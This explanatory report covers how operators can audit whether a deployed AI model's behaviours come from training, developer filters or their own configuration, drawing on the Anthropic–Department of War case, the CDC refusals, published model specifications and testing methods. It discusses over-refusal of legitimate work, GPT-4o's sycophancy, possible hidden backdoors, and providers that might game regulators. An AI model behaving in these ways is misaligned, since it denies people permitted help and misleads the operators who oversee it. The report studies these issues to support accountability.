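# Auditing which behaviours of a deployed AI model were fixed by training and which by the operator

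## What shapes a deployed model's behaviour

Many companies and public agencies build on AI models that another firm trained. They can change some of a model's behaviour by configuring it, but not the rest. For example, a bank can instruct its customer-service assistant to answer in French or avoid discussing investments, but the assistant may decline certain questions whatever instructions the bank writes. Auditing here means examining the model and the software around it to find out where such a behaviour comes from, and so whether the bank could have changed it.

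Three parties are involved. The *developer* trains the model, as Anthropic trains Claude and OpenAI trains the GPT models. The *operator* puts the developer's model to use in its own product or work; it can configure the model but did not train it. The *user* sends the requests, and may be the operator's customer, its employee or the operator itself. (OpenAI's documents give the name "developer" to the firm's customers, who are operators in the sense used here.)

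### The layers behind an answer

A language model's *weights* are a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer first sets them in pre-training, by running the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The pre-trained model can continue almost any text. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge from the text it was trained on, along with any slant that text had.

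Later training moves the same weights towards the behaviour the developer wants, such as following instructions, keeping to a certain tone or declining some requests. Part of this training concerns format. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, says that OpenAI trains them on text laid out as conversations, in which the model plays only the assistant. Both stages adjust the same weights, which contain no record of which stage a given habit came from.

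Developers usually add protections outside the weights as well. Anthropic's are on the public record because of a lawsuit over the US government's decision to bar the company from federal work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic uses "alignment" training to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. It runs safeguards that detect, in real time, activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and that sometimes intervene. It also requires users to agree to a usage policy that rules out certain applications. Of the three, only training changes the weights. The safeguards act on the traffic to and from the model, and the policy is a promise by users rather than part of the software.

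*Developer-side safeguards* are the filters, hidden prompts and rerouting steps that the developer or a hosting company runs around the model. They can differ a lot between versions of the same product. Since March 2025 the US Department of War (the government's preferred name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a set of dedicated models for national security work. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguard is reduced to a monitor that records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

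As another safeguard, OpenAI may insert its own system messages into the input to steer the model, and an operator using OpenAI's API may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. The operator may therefore be unable to tell whether a refusal came directly from the model's weights, from a hidden instruction or from a filter's stock response.

*Operator configuration* covers everything that the operator can set. The main item is the *system prompt*, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, which the developer trains the model to rank above the user's instructions. The operator also chooses which tools the model may call, such as web search, runs any filters of its own, and picks the sampling settings. The model's weights give a probability for each possible next token and the software draws one, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer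 on the next. Anyone testing a model is therefore mostly measuring how often it behaves in a given way.

The usage policy restricts what people may do with the model but does not change the model itself. As of January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Department of War permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that the company never tested Claude for either prohibited use. Nobody can therefore tell from the policy whether Claude Gov would decline a request for help with one of them,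 comply, or comply but do the job badly.

### Hard limits, defaults and side effects

Operators can override some of the behaviour trained into a model's weights, but not all of it. OpenAI has published a detailed scheme that determines what they can override, based on levels of authority. Root rules come only from OpenAI's specification, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's own system messages can override system rules, but operators and users cannot. Operators can override everything lower down, which includes most of OpenAI's preferences about style and tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reduces the scheme to hard rules and defaults. The rule against helping a user make a bomb is a hard rule, which no instruction from a user or operator should override. The policy against abuse is a *default*, a trained behaviour that the operator or user can switch off by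 instruction, so the model should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted.

Some defaults are harder to switch off than others, so an operator can easily mistake a default for a fixed behaviour. OpenAI intends its guidelines on tone to be overridable by hints. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. It intends its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity to be overridable only by an explicit instruction. Suppose a debating club sets up a practice partner and describes the club in the system prompt, but never tells the model to argue one side. The model keeps giving balanced answers, and the club concludes that the balance is built in. An explicit instruction to argue one side might have shown that it was only a default.

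Some trained behaviours appear only when a particular topic, phrase or situation occurs. These *conditional behaviours* can be hard limits or defaults. For example, OpenAI applies extra safeguards for users under 18, and an operator whose testers all write as adults may never see them. OpenAI publishes that rule, but a backdoor in the weights would be an unpublished conditional behaviour. A Department of War memorandum, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

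Training also produces behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI says that training can accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the specification, and that it treats such cases as serious bugs. Training also cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. The subtlest problem is generalisation, where a model gives the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behaves wrongly when the situation changes. For example, a model's training might include many refusals to help people grow dangerous pathogens, which the developer meant to teach it to react to dangerous intent. If the model learns to react to the pathogens' names instead, it will also refuse an epidemiologist who asks how one of them spreads.

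When no system prompt removes a refusal, an operator cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the developer intended it or training produced it by accident. Finding out requires information about how the model was trained.

### What makes a constraint training-derived

A *training-derived constraint* is a limit or tendency in behaviour that comes from the weights and persists whatever the operator configures. It need not be deliberate. Two comparisons pick it out. If someone keeps the weights and changes the configuration, the behaviour stays. If someone keeps the configuration and the safeguards but swaps in weights trained differently on the point in question, the behaviour goes. Other sources of behaviour give different results:

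| Source of the behaviour | New configuration, same weights | New weights, same configuration and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Training-derived constraint | stays | goes |
| Default | goes, with the right instruction | goes |
| Developer-side safeguard | stays | stays |
| Operator configuration | goes | stays |
| Inability | stays | goes, if the new weights are more capable |

An auditor cannot establish that training fixed a behaviour by changing the operator's configuration alone. No system prompt can switch off a developer's filter, so a refusal that persists under every prompt may come from the weights or from the filter. Changing the weights while keeping the filter the same would separate the two, but an operator can seldom arrange this, because a developer that releases a new model may revise its safeguards on the same day. Nobody outside the company then knows which change altered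 the behaviour.

The weights, at least, do not change between tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude models deployed on the Department of War's systems cannot change on their own, and that an update requires training a new model to replace the old one.

OpenAI's system-level rules fit the definition a little awkwardly. Where OpenAI has trained such a rule into a model, the rule should hold against any operator, but OpenAI can lift it with a message, without changing the weights. A developer can therefore sometimes remove a trained refusal without retraining the model. The rule is still a constraint for the operator, because the definition depends on what the operator can configure.

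In the table, inability gives the same pattern as a constraint, so the two comparisons cannot tell them apart. A model that cannot read Sumerian will fail under every system prompt and may succeed with better weights. The difference is whether the model could do the task if nothing held it back. OpenAI's specification makes this distinction. Under it, the model should set aside an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one or is beyond its capabilities, and in the second case it should say explicitly that it cannot do the task. But a model's explanation is only more output and may be wrong. Its performance on a similar task is better evidence. If a model summarises a technical paper on wheat rust but declines to summarise an equally technical one on anthrax, the first summary shows that it can summarise technical papers.

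Some of a model's limitations come from how it is deployed rather than from its weights. For example, a model without a search tool cannot look up this week's influenza figures, but the operator can fix that by supplying the tool.

A contract may also restrict a use because the model isn't capable of it. Anthropic says it lacks confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare, and gives this as a reason for prohibiting that use. This judgement about Claude's abilities doesn't establish whether its weights contain any constraint on the subject.

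### The CDC refusals

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter.

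Several layers could have produced the refusals. Later training is an obvious candidate, since it could have given Claude a hard limit on some topic in disease research, a default that a better system prompt would have lifted, or a side effect like the one that affected the imaginary epidemiologist. The real-time safeguards are just as plausible, since they can intervene on the commercial model. The configuration may also have contributed. Outside partners helped with the repair, so they may have helped with the original set-up, and a cautious system prompt or an extra filter added there would have looked the same to the user. The usage policy cannot have refused anything itself, though it may have guided what Anthropic trained for and what its safeguards were meant to detect. Pre-training seems the least likely cause, because it tends to leave gaps in knowledge, and the court described refusals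 rather than wrong answers.

Comparing the commercial version with Claude Gov does not show whether the model's weights or a filter stopped a prompt. Claude Gov consists of dedicated models and its monitor cannot block anything, so a prompt that failed on the commercial version but worked on Claude Gov could have worked because of different weights or because of the missing filter. The order also contains no report that anyone ran the CDC's prompts on both.

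The repair would be better evidence if its details were known. If the CDC kept the same weights and the refusals stopped, the cause was probably a filter, a default, or a trained rule that Anthropic could lift from its side. If the CDC moved to a different model, the original model's weights may have caused the refusals. The order quotes an Anthropic executive's declaration that the company worked "to enable use of the model", which suggests that the CDC kept the same model but doesn't explain how Anthropic enabled its use.

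The order therefore establishes that the refusals happened on the commercial model and that Anthropic and its partners dealt with them. It does not identify which layer caused the refusals or quote any prompts. Its account of the episode cites two declarations by a Department of War official but repeats no technical detail from either.

The argument in the courtroom was no more precise. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) is a live paraphrase of the 30 July hearing. By Parloff's account, the government's lawyer cited the CDC episode as a further sign of risk, and Judge Rita Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions. The lawyer answered that a "guardrail" had still stopped the CDC from doing something it was permitted to do, and that the department feared the same thing where the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake.

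"Guardrail" can mean a trained refusal or a filter, and whether the department's fear is justified depends a good deal on which it was. A filter on the commercial product would not apply to Claude Gov, but a trained refusal might carry over if the Claude Gov models share some of the commercial model's training.

People disagree about how an operator could find out more than this. Some think the developer's own disclosures, especially its published specification, give an operator the information it needs. Others would test the model from outside by sending it many inputs under many configurations and reading its outputs. A third group thinks only auditors with access to the weights and training records can say which behaviours came from training. Some doubt that any audit can settle the question, in which case the operator can only trust the supplier or drop it.

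## The view that the developer's disclosures are enough

On this view, an operator who wants to know which behaviours training fixed should read what the developer has published and ask the developer about the rest. The US government buys AI largely on this basis. Vought (2025), writing as director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to collect documents from vendors and, where practicable, to avoid demanding model weights.

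### The case for relying on disclosure

Whether a refusal is deliberate depends on what the developer intended, which the model's weights don't record. The developer has the training data, the instructions it gave to whoever rated the model's answers, and the logs of its filters. It can also run the model with the filters off, which an operator usually cannot. When Claude refused the CDC's prompts, Anthropic could presumably have found out fairly quickly whether a filter was responsible, while an outsider would have needed a long series of tests to make a decent guess.

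Publication also makes the developer answerable, because without a published rule a company can call any given refusal a policy or a mistake, whichever suits it. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that published rules constrain a company because it has to change them openly. When the first Model Spec came out in 2024, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed it because it would give outsiders some grounds for judging whether odd behaviour in ChatGPT was intended or a side effect.

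There is also a practical argument for relying on disclosures. A hospital planning a poisons helpline needs to know, before spending any money, whether an instruction can get the model to discuss lethal doses. If the developer publishes a list of fixed limits, the hospital's staff can look this up in a few minutes. The model's weights would be of no use to them, since hardly any hospital employs people who could interpret billions of numbers.

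### Looking up a limit in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's specification is close to such a list. It gives each section one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025), so an operator can find the section that covers a behaviour and see whether an instruction should change it. OpenAI calls the operator's level "developer".

| Level | Who sets instructions at this level | What an operator can do about them |
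|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, in detailed policies or by system message | Nothing, though OpenAI can vary them by product or type of user |
| Developer | The operator; the Spec supplies some defaults | Override the defaults explicitly |
| User | The user; the Spec supplies some defaults | Override them explicitly, as the user can with the defaults |
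| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Override them explicitly or just through context |

To resolve conflicts, the model is meant to gather every instruction that might apply, drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, and then drop any that a later instruction at the same level replaces. If two root rules conflict, it should do nothing. Text in a web page or a tool's output has no authority of its own, so an instruction on a website to ignore the operator should have no effect.

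According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the top level was called Platform until September 2025 and had the same authority as System. OpenAI then renamed it Root and placed it above System, which showed the rules that even OpenAI's own messages could not override.

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The division of labour between OpenAI and operators has not changed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while operators direct their applications within those boundaries. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain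 of command fundamentally unchanged. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists no later revision up to 24 November.

One rule did change level, though. The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions dropped from root to user level. Suppose a logistics firm has an agent that keeps stopping to ask before it deletes old shipping records. On 28 October the firm could have read the Spec and concluded that no instruction would remove the habit. Two days later the same lookup would have suggested that an explicit instruction might. (The practical difference may be small. thezvi reports that Claude Opus, asked about the change, thought it altered little, given what users could already do.)

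The firm's model was the same on both days. A new Spec does not change weights that OpenAI has already trained, so an operator needs to know which version goes with its model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead. The company said with the October release that its current models did not yet fully reflect the update, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The release notes also record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so an operator that checked the Spec only when it signed its contract could be well out of date.

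The system level is the hardest for an operator to look up, because OpenAI can set rules there by hidden message. OpenAI has promised more transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, including by system message. It encourages operators on its API to follow the same principles in their products, but it does not extend the promise to changes OpenAI itself makes to an operator's model, such as one a bank uses for customer service.

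### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. The company published the document in January 2026 and uses it directly in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that this includes producing synthetic training data and ranking the model's answers. Because Anthropic uses the document in training, an operator can treat it as some evidence about the weights.

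Like the Model Spec, the constitution has fixed limits and adjustable defaults. The firmest limits are the *hard constraints*, a short list of things that Claude should never do, such as significantly helping with a bioweapons attack, and no operator can lift them. For other behaviour, Anthropic sets outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's defaults within those bounds, and users can adjust further within what the operator allows. A few protections for users hold whatever the operator instructs. For example, an operator can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

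Most of what Claude declines to do is on neither list, because Anthropic prefers to train judgement. Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and it uses them where the stakes are especially high. Elsewhere it worries that a model will apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but it makes the lookup harder. If Claude, deployed as a debt collector's assistant, won't write a threatening letter, the collector can find relevant considerations in the constitution, such as honesty and harm to the recipient, but can't find out from it how Claude weighed them or whether more background in the system prompt would change its answer.

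In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany gives a fair assessment of the constitution as a disclosure. He says it contributes meaningfully to transparency because it defines terms, ranks priorities, works through examples and even includes the awkward point that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. But he notes that many parts set out broad principles without clear-cut rules, and he thinks it could have been more transparent.

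Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which should never conflict with the constitution but may add detail that a reader of the constitution alone would miss. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so an agency using Claude Gov would have to ask Anthropic how much of the constitution applies.

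### What a buyer can ask for

Published specifications are the same for every customer, but a large buyer can ask for more. Vought's memorandum M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, sets out what US agencies should request. It implements an executive order against "woke AI", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The memorandum covers new purchases of language models and, where practicable, existing contracts. It does not apply to national security systems, so the Department of War's use of Claude Gov is probably exempt.

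Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- the acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards, which are reports that often summarise how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- guides and tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

An agency could collect all of these disclosures and still not know why a particular prompt failed. The use policy would not explain it, and a summary of training is unlikely to cover individual refusals.

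The optional requests are more useful for an audit. An agency may ask about the model's system-level prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and anything done in pre-training or later training that affects factual accuracy. It may also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. It may request bias evaluations and their methods, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, and a description of the controls open to the customer, including system instructions that add to the model's existing ones. With all these answers, an agency could attribute many behaviours to the weights, the developer's safeguards or its own configuration without running any tests.

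Agencies often buy a model through a reseller or as part of another firm's software. The vendor may have added its own filters, prompts or further training, and an agency may ask it to disclose them. But Vought warns that a vendor further from the original developer will generally have less information to give, and that getting more depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

He advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data" such as model weights, and to seek enough documentation to assess how the vendor manages risk. He also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

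The European Union has made disclosure to operators a legal duty. Article 53 of its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must let those firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their obligations under the Act. Developers can still protect trade secrets, and the duty does not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

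Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the developer intends the model for, its acceptable use policies, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate it. Where applicable, the developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data. Nothing on the list specifically requires a developer to say which refusals it trained in or what hidden instructions it adds. The general duty to explain "limitations" might cover these, but a developer could argue that it doesn't.

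Annex XI, which covers the documentation a developer must keep for regulators, goes further and requires training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. A developer in the EU therefore has to write down much of what an auditor would want to know, but the right to request it belongs to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the operator gets less detailed documentation.

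### How closely models follow their specifications

A list of intended limits is only useful if the model has them. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SpecEval* with a deliberately modest standard: a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. They call this three-way consistency, because the specification, the answers and the judgement all come from the same company.

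The procedure starts from a single statement, such as OpenAI's instruction to be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 generates a situation where the statement matters, for example a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and writes prompts for it. The model under test answers them. A judge model then uses the statement and the prompt to mark each answer as compliant or not. The researchers kept 20 prompts for each of 118 statements, 2,360 in total, and checked a small random sample by hand. They gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers.

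Only three of the six developers had published what the researchers counted as a specification. Anthropic's model complied with its developer's specification 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some statements that an operator might care a lot about, including those on avoiding political manipulation and giving advice in regulated fields such as medicine or law.

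These figures are easy to over-read. The researchers chose prompts to draw out a range of compliant and non-compliant answers, so the 75.9% figure doesn't show how often OpenAI's model follows its rules in ordinary use. They also tested each company's models against different rules. For Anthropic they used its 2023 constitution, and for Google they used a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot. Google may never have meant those rules for the Gemini models tested. GPT-4.1 helped select all the prompts, and it's hard to say whether that made the test harder or easier for OpenAI.

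The judges made mistakes as well. Under one OpenAI statement, the model should help prevent imminent harm but stick to disclaimers and generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. When Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that models had been marked down for explaining how to perform CPR, which a bystander needs to know when someone collapses. The judges had applied the statement's wording in a way that defeated its purpose. A low score can therefore mean that the specification is badly written.

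The results are also old. The Claude models tested were versions 3.5 and 3.7, and Anthropic has since replaced the constitution they were tested against. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own suite, Model Spec Evals, which tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that newer models broadly do better than older ones, and that a small part of the gain comes from judging old models against newer rules. The suite is useful, but OpenAI designed it, wrote the rules and trained the models.

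SpecEval measures whether a model follows a statement when prompted, but it doesn't test what happens when an operator instructs the model to do the opposite. A hard rule and a default could therefore both get a perfect score. To confirm that a limit is fixed, someone would have to try to override it with operator instructions.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

The more basic weakness of the disclosure view is that a specification lists only what the developer wanted. Training also produces limits the developer did not want, such as the refusal the imaginary epidemiologist received, and the developer can't list these in advance because it doesn't know about them. The specification also doesn't cover everything that shapes the weights. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*, points out that the choice of training data or architecture can alter how a model behaves. OpenAI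 deliberately leaves such details out of the Spec, which it calls "an interface, not an implementation".

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, which went against OpenAI's specification. Ahmed and colleagues recount that the company blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals in training, and disclosed more about its tests of model behaviour only much later. The specification helped people recognise the flattery as a fault, but an operator who had relied on it to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong.

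Suppose the epidemiologist's employer checks the specification and finds that it permits ordinary questions about how a disease spreads. The employer now knows that the developer did not intend the refusal, but not whether the weights or a filter produced it, or whether a better system prompt would prevent it. The Model Spec can't show whether the weights or a filter produced the refusal, even in principle, because it describes the model but not the monitoring and enforcement around it.

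M-26-04 has a similar gap. Under its neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements into a model's outputs. A political slant picked up by accident from the training text would not obviously break that rule, though the agency's staff would still get slanted answers. The optional bias evaluations could catch it if the agency asks for them and the vendor tested the right topics.

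A defender of disclosure can reply that developers should disclose more. Software companies publish lists of known faults, and an AI developer could do the same for each model, including any unintended refusals it has discovered. Anthropic has promised something similar. It admits that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and says it will be open about where the two differ, for example in its system cards. OpenAI could state which version of the Spec it trained each model to follow, and publish test results for each rule, with and without an operator's instruction to break it.

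Developers could also label each refusal with a code showing whether a filter or the model had blocked the request. An operator could then immediately distinguish two of the most likely causes. The CDC's staff could have seen on screen which one it was. The codes would also show a person trying to get round the safeguards which one to attack, but a developer could limit them to customers it has vetted or release them only when a customer asks about a particular failure. Similarly, an operator may not need the full text of a hidden system message if the developer tells it that the message exists and which topics it covers.

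These additions would help only with accidental limits that the developer has found. A developer tests for problems it has thought of, on subjects its staff know something about, so a veterinary practice or a tax office could easily run into a refusal that nobody at the developer has seen. Disclosure also fails if the developer has a reason to hide something, such as a slant that a government pressed it to add. M-26-04 lets an agency ask about changes made for foreign governments and end the contract if the vendor won't fix a breach. The threat of ending the contract works only if the agency can catch a false or incomplete answer, and for that it needs evidence that did not come from the vendor.

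## The view that testing from outside is enough

On this view, an operator should find out for itself which behaviours its settings control by sending the model many requests under many configurations and studying the answers. This takes only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, which every paying customer has.

### The case for measuring outputs

Only the model's outputs reach an operator's customers. If a pharmacy's assistant won't discuss insulin doses, customers go without an answer whether or not the developer intended the refusal. A test can also find limits that nobody wrote down, and it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Anyone with the same access can repeat it. An operator that publishes its prompts and settings lets the developer, a regulator or a rival check whether the model behaves as the operator claims.

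In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Neumann, Sargeant and Singh argue that a system prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves. It records what its author wanted, but the same wording can have different effects in different models, tasks and contexts, so a regulator that certifies a model on its instructions may be certifying only an intention. A provider could also write the instructions a regulator hopes to see, then use further training to make the model behave differently. The researchers want assessors to test outputs across contexts and languages, check for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers, and repeat the tests whenever the prompt changes.

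They base this partly on their review of 287 papers, *Prompt Governance?* (2026), in which they found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. Some papers report that stating a value in the prompt reduces unsafe outputs. Others report that models follow the values their developers gave them more reliably than values someone else writes into the prompt.

Anthropic has used the testing argument in court. The company told a federal appeals court in April that it has no access to Claude once the Department of War deploys it (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). Anthropic also says the department can test models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. A department worried about hidden guardrails can therefore look for them in advance.

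This argument is stronger for the department than for most operators. Claude Gov has no blocking filter, so the department could rule out a real-time filter as the cause of any refusal it found in testing. The model's weights also stay fixed, so the department could expect the refusal to remain after deployment. A bank that uses a commercial model through the developer's interface can't do either.

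### The configuration grid

The method puts numbers on the two comparisons that pick out a training-derived constraint, changing first the configuration and then the weights.

1. Choose one behaviour and write a scoring rule for it. "Refuses" might cover only flat refusals, or also answers that leave out the part the user wanted. Two people applying the rule should nearly always agree.
2. Write a set of test prompts, with a matched set that differs only on the point in question. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used this technique on ten models, keeping a political request the same and changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. This guards against mistaking an inability for a constraint.
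3. Run the same prompts under four configurations: no system prompt, a neutral one ("You are a helpful assistant"), one that permits the behaviour and one that forbids it.
4. Work out how often the behaviour occurs under each configuration, and how far the rate moves between them.
5. Keep one configuration and run the prompts on different weights.

Write *b* for the behaviour, *w* for the weights and *c* for the configuration. The rate is

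p(b | w, c) = answers that show b ÷ prompts sent,

where the vertical bar means "given". The range over configurations is

R(b, w) = max p(b | w, c) − min p(b | w, c),

with the maximum and minimum taken over every configuration tested. For a second set of weights, w′, the effect of the swap is

D(b, c) = p(b | w, c) − p(b | w′, c).

A fixed behaviour has a small R and a large D. The auditor also has to check the lowest rate, because a behaviour that never occurs has a small R too. If a model refuses 97% of the time under its most permissive prompt, the refusal may be a constraint.

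A prompt that forbids a behaviour is useful for testing what a model may do unless told otherwise, such as refusing a certain request, while a prompt that permits a behaviour is useful for testing what it may do only with permission, such as swearing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A publisher wants a writing assistant for crime novelists and rents a model from a hosting company, Host A. The model is *open-weight*, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run. The publisher's staff have noticed that the assistant declines to explain how to extract a real poison from a plant, puts a content warning before violent scenes, and declines to write scenes about a character's suicide.

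The publisher writes 200 prompts for each behaviour and runs each one under all four configurations. The table gives the number of answers, out of 200, that show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | No system prompt | Neutral | Permits it | Forbids it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to explain the poison | 196 | 195 | 197 | 193 | 2 points |
| Adds a content warning | 164 | 158 | 182 | 6 | 88 points |
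| Declines to write about suicide | 181 | 180 | 183 | 179 | 2 points |

For the poison, the highest rate is 98.5% (197/200) and the lowest is 96.5% (193/200), so R is 2 percentage points. With 200 prompts, a gap that small could easily be chance. The warning drops from 91% to 3% when the system prompt forbids it, so it is a default that the publisher can switch off.

The poison and suicide refusals look the same in this table. To tell them apart, the publisher runs two more tests with the neutral prompt. The first uses the same weights on Host B, which applies no filter. The second uses a different model on Host A, which confirms that its filter has not changed.

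| Behaviour | Host A, original weights | Host B, same weights | Host A, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to explain the poison | 195 | 194 | 31 |
| Adds a content warning | 158 | 160 | 74 |
| Declines to write about suicide | 180 | 9 | 178 |

The suicide refusals almost disappear on Host B and hardly change when Host A runs different weights, so Host A's filter was producing them. The poison refusals change with the weights, and their D is (195 − 31)/200, or 82 percentage points. If the original model also explains how to extract a harmless dye from a plant, it can evidently describe extraction, so the publisher can be fairly confident that training produced the poison refusals.

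The publisher needed both swaps. If the number of poison refusals had stayed near 195 in all three columns, the most likely explanation would be that the weights and Host A's filter each blocked the requests, so removing either one left the other in place. The publisher would then have seen a change only by running different weights on Host B.

### What a developer's interface hides

Most operators can't make these swaps. They reach a closed model through its developer's interface, which includes safeguards. If *s* stands for those safeguards, the rate they measure is p(b | w, s, c). They can vary c freely, but they can't separate w from s.

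Tests through a developer's interface can therefore show which behaviours come from the operator's settings, but not whether the rest come from training or from developer-side safeguards. An operator in the publisher's position would see only the first table. It would learn that it could remove the content warning but not the two refusals, and it would not learn that the refusals had different causes.

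Testing from outside is enough for some decisions. If the publisher only wants to know whether to buy the product, a refusal counts against it equally whether it comes from the weights or a filter. The difference matters when the publisher asks for a change, because a developer can turn off a filter for one customer in an afternoon but has to do more training to change the weights. It also matters to anyone who plans to move to another host. Liu and colleagues point out that a political restriction in the software around a model applies only to that provider's service, while one in the weights remains wherever the model is hosted. They say that their own experiments "cannot separate these layers".

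Testing from outside can sometimes reveal a filter. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test of models on the status of Taiwan, some sensitive prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max produced HTTP 400 errors, a web server's code for a rejected request. This indicates that a filter caught the prompts before they reached the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Of 646 politically sensitive topics sent through the company's official interface, 12 produced an error or an empty reply.

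An error message is good evidence of a filter, but the absence of such signs does not rule one out, because an ordinary-looking refusal may still be a filter's stock response. The DeepSeek test also found many answers that left out words about facts, transparency and governance, and the interface did not show where in the system this happened. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between weights and filters "empirically opaque" for closed models.

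Some closed models are available from more than one cloud company. If a refusal occurs at one company but not at another, something outside the weights is probably responsible. A refusal that occurs at all of them could still come from a filter, since the developer may require the same safeguards everywhere.

### Censorship in open-weight models

This limit does not apply when a model's weights are published. An auditor can run the model on its own computers without the developer's filters, so a refusal that persists under every system prompt must come from the weights. Researchers have used this method to study political censorship in Chinese models. China requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, but a developer could comply by training the model, filtering the service, or both.

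DeepSeek's models seem to show both restrictions fixed by training and restrictions added by the operator. China Media Project's *deepseeking truth* (2025) relays the analyst Kevin Xu's observation that an earlier DeepSeek model would discuss Tiananmen and Xi Jinping when people hosted it on local computers, which suggests that the company's cloud software had blocked those topics. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the censorship in a different model, R1, persists when people run it privately, which suggests that it came from training.

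Naseh and colleagues drew 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and generated 30 questions on each, 2,880 in all. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and then either refused or gave a stock reply in praise of China. R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 of the topics, and to more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them.

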